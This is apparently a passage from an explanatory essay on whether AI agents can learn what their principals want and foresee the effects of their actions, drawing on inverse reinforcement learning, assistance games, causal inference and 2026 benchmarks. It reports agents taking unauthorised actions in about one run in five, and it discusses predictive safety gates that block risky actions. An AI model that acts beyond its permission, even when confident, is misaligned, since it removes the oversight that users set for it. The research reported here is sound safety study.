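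Agents overstepped their permission in 19.1 per cent of the runs in which they completed the task, almost exactly the overall rate, so doing the job well was largely separate from staying within permission. Harm also made little difference. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action caused direct harm, agents overstepped in 17.9 per cent of runs with the harmful version and 20.8 per cent with the other, a gap that could be due to chance. Another language model judged the runs, but a human checker agreed with it about overstepping in 97 of 100 sampled cases. The researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, so the true rate may be higher.

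### Why behaviour fits many goals

A principal has to communicate permission, but an agent might be able to learn her preferences by watching her. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes behaviour and searches for the reward that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it.

Let π be Dana's policy, the rule that gives the action she takes in each situation. The algorithm looks for a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, such that no other policy would earn more reward in total than π. Since people make mistakes, many versions assume instead that Dana chooses action a in situation s with a probability proportional to

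e^(βQ(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect after that action and β measures how reliably she picks the best one.

Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. If Dana moves old drawings to a second disk every Friday, she may like a tidy folder, need the space or want a backup. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, since every policy is then equally good. Watching her in other circumstances helps. If she stops moving the drawings after buying a larger disk, she probably did it for the space. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) accepts that observing optimal behaviour in enough different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity. The remaining ambiguity, such as the units in which the reward is measured, is harmless.

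Their own result concerns people who do not act optimally, and whose way of falling short is unknown. They describe a person with a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all of the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. A pair explains Dana's behaviour if p(R) = π. For every planner p they define an opposite planner −p, which does with any reward what p would do with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that

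(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

So if the pair (p, R) explains everything Dana does, then (−p, −R) explains it equally well. Suppose she always keeps her current drawings safe. She could be rational and want to keep them, or she could be anti-rational and want them destroyed, but always take the action that serves this goal worst. Both descriptions predict the same actions in every situation, so observing more of her behaviour cannot show which is correct. An agent trying to help her would protect the drawings if it accepted the first description and delete them if it accepted the second.

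In fact any reward function can be made to fit, because a planner might ignore the reward and produce π regardless. Dana would then want nothing in particular and act entirely out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show how badly an agent can do without knowing the reward function. Whatever policy the agent adopts, there is a possible reward function on which it falls at least half as far short of the best policy as the worst mistake available would.

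Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest description, as scientists often do with theories that fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two programs are almost the same length. The description on which Dana acts purely out of habit is among the shortest, because it needs little more than her policy, which every description has to produce. A believable description has to include much more, such as how strongly each bias affects her. Anchoring, for example, lets an irrelevant number influence how much people will pay for something, and it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that (p, R) and (−p, −R) are almost equally complex in any reasonable programming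 language. They conjecture that believable descriptions are longer than the absurd ones, and support this with arguments like those above.

This strong result applies to people as well as machines. People also see only each other's behaviour, yet they mostly agree about what others want and when others are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they don't learn these from observation alone. To argue from this result that AI systems cannot learn intent, a sceptic therefore has to show that a machine cannot acquire the same assumptions.

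### Whether language supplies the missing assumptions

Human language is an obvious source of evidence about intent. People often write that someone deleted a file by mistake, regretted it, or must have been out of their mind. A model that predicts such sentences well has learned a good deal about when people call an action a mistake and what they think the person really wanted.

Summers Stay made an early version of this case. Researchers had spent decades writing common sense into databases by hand, and the results were brittle. A database might contain the fact that gasoline causes a fire hazard and still return nothing for a query about what gasoline tends to do, because nobody had written the rule connecting the two. He proposed learning the meanings of words from large collections of text instead, as positions in a space where related concepts lie close together. Researchers can use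 such a space to complete analogies that nobody wrote down. If a bear threatens a hiker, for example, the position calculated for what a shark threatens is close to "snorkeler". He also warned that these methods were unreliable and poorly understood, and that they inherited the biases of the text.

One objection to relying on language is that writing and speaking are behaviour too. If Dana says "keep the photographs", she could want them kept, or she could be an anti-rational speaker who wants them gone and always asks for the opposite of what she wants. Both descriptions would fit everything she has ever said equally well, so the proof still applies if text is treated purely as more evidence.

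But a language model can break the tie with an assumption that comes from people, as Armstrong and Mindermann say it must. The people who wrote its training text and rated its answers assume that others mostly want what they ask for, and training carries this assumption into the model's answers. An agent trained this way could learn what most people would say Dana wants, rather than inferring it from her behaviour alone. Courts apply roughly the same standard when they ask what a reasonable person would have understood.

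What most people would say is only a starting point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so the assumptions a model absorbs will depend on who wrote the text and who rated the answers. An agent also can't infer from general knowledge about architects that Tom has no copies, or that Dana believes he does, so it has to keep track of what this particular person knows.

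### Tests of whether models infer and use mental states

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe, want and know. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Gu, Tafjord and colleagues tested models for it with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked models whether Mary knows about the mould and whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould. They also told the models that she paid, and asked whether that was reasonable. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

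GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly answered 95.6 per cent of the questions about knowledge, but only 49.5 per cent of those about behaviour and 15.3 per cent of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. The researchers later added GPT-5, from 2025, which scored 98.5, 64.4 and 40.0 per cent. A score far below 50 per cent is worse than guessing and means that the model regularly judged Mary as though she knew about the mould. The last question may be slightly ambiguous, since a reader who knows about the mould could call the purchase unwise, but Gu and colleagues report that people were more consistent across the three questions.

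Models did better when the researchers reminded them of the answers they had already given about Mary's knowledge. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent on behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent on judgement. GPT-4o still scored only 42.2 per cent on judgement. Asking models to think step by step usually helped less. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length that the neighbour would keep a safe distance, without considering that the neighbour couldn't see the snake.

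In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) asked whether language models lack the ability to apply what they know about someone's beliefs, or have it but fail to use it. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4 per cent of SimpleToM's questions about knowledge but only 28.9 per cent of those about behaviour. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2 per cent, which suggests that much of the ability was there. Showing the model a solved example from a related story instead raised the behaviour score to 66.0 per cent but lowered the judgement score from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. Saxena and colleagues leave the question open, and they tested only three fairly small models. The scores also seem to depend on how researchers run the test, since Gu and colleagues had reported 54.6 per cent on judgement for the same model, about twice the 26.2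 per cent that Saxena and colleagues started from.

Predicting what Mary will do only requires answering a question about her. An agent also has to take other people's knowledge into account when it acts. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the first ability literal theory of mind and the second functional theory of mind. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested both in a simulated house. Several agents had to complete a task together, such as putting a bowl on a table, but each had access to different rooms, knew different facts and could send only a few messages. To succeed, an agent had to work out what its partners didn't know and tell them. Every task had also passed a trial in which all the agents knew everything, so failures were unlikely to come from moving around or handling objects.

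On a set of hard tasks, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they correctly answered 45 per cent of questions about what the other agents knew. Juneja and colleagues traced 93 per cent of a sample of failures to problems such as withheld information and messages sent to the wrong partner. The zero scores are partly due to how the tasks were generated. The program that wrote them used examples, 90 per cent of which were tasks that leading models had failed. On the standard set, where that share was 80 per cent, the gap between task completion and correct answers varied widely among models. OpenAI's o3 completed 12.5 per cent of attempts and answered 34.2 per cent of the questions correctly, while Gemini Pro completed 39.2 per cent and answered 27.5 per cent correctly.

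The evidence shows that a model's correct answer to a question about someone's beliefs is a poor guide to how it will act. Dana's agent might say, if asked, that Dana doesn't know Tom has no copies, and still delete the photographs without telling her. However, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that models know what people think but can't act on it.

### Assistance games

An agent that is unsure what its principal wants could take that uncertainty into account. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalised this idea in a model now also called an assistance game. The paper starts from two problems with copying a goal from behaviour. First, a robot that watches people in the morning and copies their goal could end up wanting coffee for itself, which nobody wants. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches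 the robot poorly, because she never shows it where the spare coffee is or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate.

In an assistance game, a human and a robot both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. Its aim is fixed, to get the human what she wants, and what it learns is how to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is a best pair of strategies in which everything the robot needs from the past is contained in its current beliefs about θ.

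An example with office supplies illustrates the model. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human acts once, making two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. If she makes two paperclips, the robot concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, takes the average of 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 90 × 0.52 = 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own items, but a robot that recognises this as a sign of a balanced preference will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She therefore does best by choosing items that teach the robot her preference, even though she would like two paperclips slightly more.

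This works only if the robot interprets her action correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot learns from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. If she makes one paperclip and one staple, a robot that expects people to make what they like best will interpret this differently from a robot that expects them to teach. Assistance games give the agent a reason to keep learning, but to interpret the evidence it still needs an assumption about how goals lead to behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be indispensable.

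Intent is harder to learn when there are several principals, as when Dana shares a folder with Tom. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) studies a robot that watches several people make choices and then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each person may then gain by exaggerating their preferences. If Tom wants to keep every old drawing and suspects that Dana wants them all gone, he may act as though each one were precious. The paper examines how far having to live with choices they don't really like discourages people from exaggerating.

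### Whether to ask or delete

The value of knowing that one is uncertain shows up in a small calculation. Suppose that Dana's agent is 90 per cent sure that she wants the photographs deleted. Deleting them is worth 1 if it is right and costs 20 if it is wrong. Asking her first is worth 0.8, a little less than a correct deletion because it interrupts her. The expected value of deleting is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1,

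so deleting is much worse than asking, and worse than doing nothing, which is worth 0. In general, if the agent's confidence is p, deleting beats asking only when

p − 20(1 − p) > 0.8,

which means that p must exceed 20.8/21, or about 99 per cent. If the value of asking rises with p, because a yes becomes more likely and allows the deletion to go ahead, the agent needs to be surer still. With an interruption that costs 0.1, asking is worth p − 0.1, and the threshold becomes 99.5 per cent.

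An agent that acted on the most likely reading of Dana's words would delete the photographs, because it considers that reading nine times as likely as the alternative. The calculation shows why this is a mistake, but it doesn't imply that the agent should ask about everything. If the agent can move the photographs to a recycle bin, so that a mistake loses only 0.5, acting is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, slightly more than asking.

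But both inputs can be wrong. If the agent is 99.8 per cent confident but right in only 90 per cent of such cases, it will delete without asking and lose 1.1 on average each time. Uncertainty about the goal protects Dana only if the agent is uncertain in the right cases. Experiments are needed to measure how often current agents ask when they should.

The agent also needs a source for the figure of 20. In an assistance game, it is part of the reward function, and the designers choose which values of θ the agent considers possible. If a photograph is worth no more than the disk space it takes up under all of those values, nothing Dana does will teach the agent that losing the photographs could reduce the reward by 20. Nobody writes out such a list for a language model, so the figure would have to come from what its training has taught it about site photographs, or from Dana, who might not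 think to mention it until the photographs are gone.

Permission is also hard to represent in this calculation. If Dana has told the agent to ask before deleting anything, an agent that is justifiably 99.8 per cent sure does better on these numbers by deleting without asking, but it exceeds its authority. Even with a penalty for unauthorised deletions, a large enough expected benefit would outweigh any finite penalty. Someone who says "ask me first" usually means that the agent should ask even when it is sure.

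## What data can teach about the effects of acting

The calculation about Dana's photographs treated the effects of deletion as known. In practice, an agent has to predict the effects of its actions from what it has learned.

A consequence of an action is a difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose an agent looks after a company's web server and can respond to a fault by restarting the server or waiting. If it restarts the server and the website comes back, the recovery is a consequence of the restart only if the site would otherwise have stayed down. If the fault was about to clear anyway, the restart achieved nothing and may have erased some customers' half-finished orders.

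This definition gives an odd result when either of two causes would be enough to produce the effect. If two agents send the same delete command at the same moment, either command alone would have deleted the file, so neither agent made a difference, even though together they deleted it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to assign blame, but less of a problem for an agent choosing what to do, because it only needs to know how things will differ if it acts.

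Every consequence of an action involves a comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. A record of events contains only what happened, so whether an agent can learn consequences from data depends on what supplies the other side of the comparison.

### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Pearl (2018), a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorts questions about cause and effect into a three-level hierarchy. In *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) match the levels to seeing, doing and imagining.

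A question about seeing concerns what we can infer about one observation from another. An example is how often the server recovered in the cases where operators restarted it, written P(recovery | restart).

Questions about doing concern what would happen if someone set a variable by acting on it, regardless of what would normally determine its value. One example is how often the server would recover if the agent restarted it after every fault. Pearl writes this as P(recovery | do(restart)).

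A question about imagining is about how a particular past case would have turned out if something had been different. For example, the operators restarted the server last night and it stayed down. Would it have recovered if they had left it alone?

An agent deciding what to do needs to know what would happen if it took each possible action. Someone who asks afterwards whether the agent's restart caused last night's outage is asking the third kind of question, about what would have happened without the restart.

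Bareinboim and colleagues define all three with a structural causal model. The model has a list of variables, each with a function that sets its value from other variables and from background factors outside the model. It also includes probabilities for the background factors. In the server example, chance sets the severity of a fault, the operators choose an action based on the severity, and both affect recovery. To answer a question about seeing, one runs the functions and counts the results. For a question about doing, one replaces the function for the action with a fixed value, such as "restart", and runs the rest unchanged. For a question about imagining, one first uses what happened to work out the likely background factors, then changes the action and runs the model again with those factors.

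### A misleading log

Suppose half of the server's faults are minor and half are major. Operators restart the server after 80 per cent of minor faults and 20 per cent of major ones. When they restart it, the server recovers cleanly from 90 per cent of minor faults and 30 per cent of major ones. When they wait, it recovers cleanly from 95 per cent of minor faults and 50 per cent of major ones. A log of 1,000 faults would look like this.

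| Severity | Restarts | Recoveries after restart | Waits | Recoveries after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 400 | 360 | 100 | 95 |
| Major | 100 | 30 | 400 | 200 |
| All | 500 | 390 (78%) | 500 | 295 (59%) |

Waiting works better than restarting the server for both minor and major faults, yet restarting comes out 19 percentage points ahead when the two are combined. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises here because operators mostly restart the server when the fault is minor and would probably have cleared anyway.

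To find out what restarting would achieve as a policy, we have to weight each severity by how common it is among all faults:

P(recovery | do(restart)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

P(recovery | do(wait)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725.

The 78 per cent in the log is an average of the same recovery rates, weighted by the shares of minor and major faults among the restarts (0.8 and 0.2). With the operators' mixture of restarts and waits, the server recovers 68.5 per cent of the time. An agent that compared the two totals and restarted after every fault would lower this to 60 per cent, while one that always waited would raise it to 72.5 per cent.

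Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which the experts' judgement deserves more respect. Doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this imaginary population occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. In the records, 74 per cent of those who took it survived, compared with 32 per cent of those who did not. If everyone took it, only 25 per cent would survive, and if nobody did, 40 per cent would. When the doctors decide, 44 per cent of patients survive, more than under either policy, because the doctors can see who has high blood pressure. If a program prescribed the drug as often as the doctors but could not see who had high blood pressure, about 36 per cent would survive.

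Dividing the server log by severity corrects the error only if two conditions hold. First, severity must be the only thing that influenced both the operators' choice and the outcome. If they also restarted more readily at night, when traffic is light and recovery is easier, the log would need a column for the time of day. Second, the operators must have tried both actions at each severity. If they never restarted during a major fault, the log has no data on how such restarts turn out.

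The severity must also be settled before the action, and the table doesn't show whether it was. Suppose instead that operators toss a coin to decide whether to restart, that a prompt restart stops many faults from becoming major, and that engineers grade each fault's severity only after it is over. Every figure in the table could be the same. 78 and 59 per cent would then be the true effects, and separating the faults by severity would give the wrong answer, because keeping faults minor is part of what a restart does. Choosing between the two calculations requires knowing when the engineers assigned the grades.

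If the log has no severity column, the company cannot correct the error from the log alone. The log then shows 500 restarts with 390 recoveries, and 500 waits with 295. A second company could have exactly the same log even though its operators toss a coin to decide whether to restart, so that severity plays no part in the choice, and restarting really does raise the chance of recovery from 59 to 78 per cent. The first company should wait and the second should restart, but any method that uses only the log will produce the same recommendation for both. A log of a million faults would only confirm the same two percentages.

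The log does limit how often each action could work. In 39 per cent of all faults, the operators restarted the server and it recovered. They didn't restart it in half of all faults, and restarting might have cleared anywhere from none to all of those. Restarting every time would therefore work in 39 to 89 per cent of cases. The same reasoning gives 29.5 to 79.5 per cent for waiting. These ranges overlap too much to show which action is better.

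The first company could find out by experiment. If its operators tossed a coin after each fault to decide whether to restart or wait, major faults would be as common among the restarts as among the waits, and the recovery rates would settle near 60 and 72.5 per cent even if nobody recorded severity. Medical researchers assign treatments at random for the same reason.

### What observation alone leaves open

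Bareinboim and colleagues prove that cases like the server log are typical. According to their causal hierarchy theorem, in almost every structural causal model the facts at one level leave some questions at the next level unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model picked at random, from any smooth distribution over models, has zero probability of being an exception.

The proof for the step from seeing to doing starts with a true model whose variables depend on one another. It then uses a rival model in which a single hidden factor sets every variable and none affects any other. With suitable probabilities for the hidden factor, the rival produces exactly the same observations, but changing one variable has no effect on the others. In the server example, the hidden factor would determine both whether the operators restart and whether the site recovers, and 68.5 per cent of faults would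 clear whatever anyone did. The log without severity is therefore compatible with a restart that harms, helps or does nothing.

An action can affect an outcome even when the two are completely uncorrelated. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated ones, but treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to three quarters. The records show no benefit because the patients whom the treatment would save never receive it.

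Knowing the effects of actions also can't always settle what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Of 100 major faults, a restart would clear 30 and waiting would clear 50. Suppose the operators restarted the server during a major fault and it stayed down. The chance that waiting would have worked depends on how far the two groups overlap. If waiting clears all 30 faults that a restart clears, it would have worked in 20 of the 70 cases where restarting fails, or 29 per cent. If the groups don't overlap, it would have worked in 50 of the 70, or 71 per cent. Experiments can't narrow this range by themselves, because nobody can both restart the server and leave it alone during the same fault.

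The theorem still allows for causal knowledge. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that much of their field works out which assumptions, added to observations, are enough to answer a causal question. One such assumption is "Severity comes first, and nothing else influences both the choice and the outcome". Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise say that studying interventions requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summarised the point as "no causes in, no causes out". A sceptic about AI can therefore ask where a system trained to predict data would get its assumptions about causes.

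### Causal parrots

A language model learning to predict text only observes a fixed record, so this stage of its training belongs to the level of seeing. If the causal hierarchy theorem applied to this stage in the simplest way, a model could not learn what actions do from any amount of text.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that the theorem leaves a loophole. Their example is the effect of altitude on temperature. Someone could collect measurements from many towns, but working out which variable affects the other takes assumptions that the measurements don't contain. They could also read the answer in an encyclopedia article, which is an observation too, but one that describes an effect. A model trained on text can therefore learn correlations between statements about causes and give the right answer without inferring it from measurements.

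*Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality But Are Not Causal* conjectures that language models answer causal questions by reciting causal facts from their training text, and calls such models causal parrots. It holds that learning from physical measurements can count as understanding, but that reading about the result does not. The conjecture would also explain why models answer some causal questions correctly and others wrongly, since a model that learns from text absorbs false statements along with true ones. The paper's tests of the models of the time favoured this account.

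The charge makes two claims, one about where a model's causal knowledge comes from and one that knowledge from that source is inferior. The first is plausible. The second is hard to reconcile with another of their statements, that a system counts as causal with respect to a question if it has the right fact about interventions, wherever that fact came from. People also learn most of what they know about causes from others. A new operator who has read that restarts tend to fail during major faults knows something useful about restarts, even though she has never tried one.

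Text also contains records of interventions, such as reports of clinical trials, repair manuals, and engineers' accounts of what they tried and what happened next. A model that learns from these records is learning about the results of actions that people took. But people often misread their own records. If thousands of operators have compared 78 with 59 per cent and written that restarting works, a model that predicts their posts well will repeat the mistake. The model also cannot learn from published text whether operators at this company restart more often when the fault is minor.

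The word "parrot" also implies that a model can't go beyond what it has read. Willig and colleagues had earlier made the testable prediction that "we cannot expect any sort of generalization in terms of causal prowess".

### Learning to experiment

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether a system could learn to be a scientist from a textbook about past experiments. They accept that passive data alone can't reveal the causes at work in a new situation, but argue that it can teach a strategy for finding them, as long as the system can act when it reaches that situation.

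Suppose a system is trained on many records of an expert at work. In each, the expert first changes every variable in turn and notes what happens, then uses the results to achieve a goal. If the system imitates the first part, it will carry out the same experiments in a new situation and get the information that the records lacked. It still has to use the results correctly, but the causal hierarchy theorem does not prevent it from learning how.

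Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent purely to imitate an expert acting on five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated because of other variables. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E. The agent experimented, discovered the link and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or choosing the variable that correlated best with the goal.

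A second test had ten variables, but only five mattered in any episode, and a cue showed the agent which five. The agent learned to experiment only on those, even for sets of variables it had not met in training. The researchers also tried Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. When given a few examples with explanations in its context, it too could apply a strategy of experimenting to new cases.

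This is good evidence against the claim that passive learning cannot lead to any new causal knowledge. It is weaker evidence about agents doing real work, because experiments in these small worlds do no harm. If an agent restarts a server during a payment run to find out what happens, it has done the damage by the time it learns the answer. It needs to know enough beforehand to tell which experiments are safe.

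Reinforcement learning is a more direct answer to the sceptic. Bareinboim and colleagues place it at the level of doing, because the system takes actions during training and receives their results. A system that has restarted a test server thousands of times, in circumstances it did not choose, has the kind of data missing from the first company's log.

What a system learns from acting still depends on which actions it took and which results it received. Training on human ratings, for example, only shows a model how raters respond to its answers. A practice environment may also differ from the real one. If 80 per cent of the faults at a new site are major, restarting every time works in only 42 per cent of cases and waiting in 59 per cent. A system that has learned only that restarts work 60 per cent of the time overall will be wrong about the new site, but one that has learned the separate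 rates for minor and major faults can work out the new figure before the first fault occurs.

### What capable agents must have learned

That example suggests that an agent which copes with changed conditions must know something about causes. Engineers have long suspected this. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but they proved something weaker. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem technically establishes only that at least one of the best controllers always responds the same way to a given state. A controller that does the same thing in every state would also satisfy this condition.

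Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about an agent whose payoff depends on its decision and on the state of its environment. Before the agent decides, someone changes the environment, for example by fixing one variable or adding noise to another, and tells the agent about the change. The agent's regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. If the agent has zero regret after every such change and every random mixture of them, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the payoff. If its regret is small, they are enough to reconstruct an approximate model, though it may miss weak causal links and its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

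To see how the proof works, imagine an agent on night duty that decides whether to call an engineer. Compared with not calling, a call is worth 1 if the fault is major and −1 if it is minor. An observer knows these values and wants to find p, the probability that a fault is major when someone has installed a software update. The observer tells the agent that someone has forced an update, and the agent calls, so p must be at least one half. Next the observer describes a gamble. With probability q someone has forced an update, and otherwise someone has made sure that the fault is minor. A call is then worth

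q(2p − 1) − (1 − q)

on average, which is zero when q = 1/(2p). If the agent stops calling once q falls below 0.625, then p must be 0.8. The observer can find the corresponding probability for a night when someone has blocked the update, and if it is lower, updates make major faults more likely. The agent never states a probability, but the points at which it changes its mind reveal them. Richens and Everitt work backwards in this way from the variables that the payoff depends on to their causes, and then to the causes of those.

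The proof needs strong assumptions. The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe. Its decision also must not change anything in the environment that affects the payoff. Calling the engineer meets this condition, but most work that agents do does not. Richens and Everitt expected they could drop this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, extends the result to decisions that do alter the environment.

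The best decision must also depend on the environment. In the server example it does not, because waiting is better for both minor and major faults. An agent that always waited would have no regret no matter how the mix of faults changed, even if it knew nothing about them.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. They were answering the view, defended by the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 1991, that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour needs no internal one. "World model" now has so many meanings that *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous. Richens and colleagues use it to mean any good approximation of the probabilities that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state.

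They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe the state fully, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities don't change over time. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If P is the true probability of some transition, an observer who sees only the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ such that

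|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a restart during a major fault works 30 per cent of the time. The observer asks the agent to restart the server in ten major faults, with the goal that either at most r restarts work or more than r do. The agent's first action commits it to one of these goals. If r is 2, an agent that makes the best choice will pick "more than 2", which has a 62 per cent chance. If r is 3, it will pick "at most 3", which has a 65 per cent chance. An observer who sees the agent switch goals when r reaches 3 can conclude that restarts work between about 26 and 36 per cent of the time.

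Longer sequences give more precise estimates. With δ at 0.1 and a true probability of 0.3, the formula allows an error of about 22 percentage points when n is 11 and 7 points when n is 101. An agent that pursues goals only for the next step need not have learned any of these probabilities. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model from agents that did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), as its title indicates, extends the claim to settings the agent can only partly observe.

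The two theorems concern different kinds of knowledge. A model can predict the next state for every action without representing how variables within a state affect each other. An agent can therefore be good at many goals in one environment without knowing whether high memory use causes slow responses or the other way round. If someone changes one of those variables directly, the agent may make mistakes. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

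Competence does not guarantee that an agent can foresee rare events. If a transition has a probability of one in a thousand, with δ at 0.1 and n at 101, the formula allows an error of almost five in a thousand. An agent could therefore treat the transition as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard of competence. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn some low-probability transitions, and a restart that destroys a database may be one of them.

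The theorems show that an agent "contains" a model only in the sense that an observer could work one out from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. A version of Block's lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, because an observer could calculate the probabilities from the table. To find evidence that a system uses its model, researchers have to look inside the system, as they did with the taxi network.

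The theorems support the sceptics' premise that judgement requires understanding, if understanding means a grasp of cause and effect. Richens and Everitt write that robust control is impossible without such a grasp. But the theorems show only that a sufficiently competent agent has a model, not that any existing system is that competent. Success on a few hundred test tasks falls far short of low regret after every possible change. A sceptic can therefore accept both theorems and still maintain that systems trained on data lack such models and will fail when conditions change.

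Richens and Everitt also make clear that their result does not overcome the limits of data. Training across many environments rewards a system for learning the causal model, but the system can't learn a model that its training data do not determine. A system that knew about servers only from the first company's log, without the severity column, would have no basis for choosing between restarting and waiting, however long its developers trained it.

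## How well present agents foresee what their actions will do

The theorems on world models don't establish whether any existing agent is competent enough for them to apply. Several experiments from 2026 test foresight more directly, by having models predict what an action will do before anyone carries it out. But an agent can correctly predict harm and still cause it. Better prediction would help if the agent that looks after the company's server wrongly expected a restart to be harmless, but not if it expected the restart to erase customers' orders and went ahead anyway.

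### Advice and vetoes

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, ran each agent without a predictor, with one it could consult if it wished, and with a gate that blocked any proposed action the predictor rated too risky. After a block, the agent received the predictor's explanation and had to propose another action, which the gate also checked.

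Four models acted as agents, none of them the strongest its developer offers. By default, each also predicted what its own actions would do. Some tasks were digital, such as filing a compliance report, with rules about which tools and records the agent could use and what information it could pass on. Others were chores in a simulated house, such as cleaning an electric fan, which the agent should switch off first. The table gives the digital results, with safety and completion each scored from 0 to 100. The safety score drops when the agent breaks rules, and the completion score includes partial credit for unfinished work.

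| Acting model | Safety alone | Safety with advice | Safety with gate | Completion alone | Completion with advice | Completion with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

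Two of the four agents, Qwen and GLM, scored lower on safety with optional advice. Qwen's drop is probably real, because its score also fell by 5.9 points when Gemini-3.7-Flash made the predictions and by 4.8 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. GLM's drop of 1.9 points could be chance, because Qwen's score without any predictor varied by about as much across the three comparisons, from 76.8 to 78.8.

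The gate made all four agents safer on digital tasks, but GLM's completion score fell by 8 points and GPT-5.6-Terra's by almost 5. The average digital task took about 850,000 tokens with the gate, 6.3 times the 135,000 it took without a predictor, and household tasks took 3.2 times as many. Each check requires another call to a language model, which has to read the history and the rules again. *DreamGuard* (2026) tries to avoid this extra computation by using a small recurrent network to keep a running estimate of risk.

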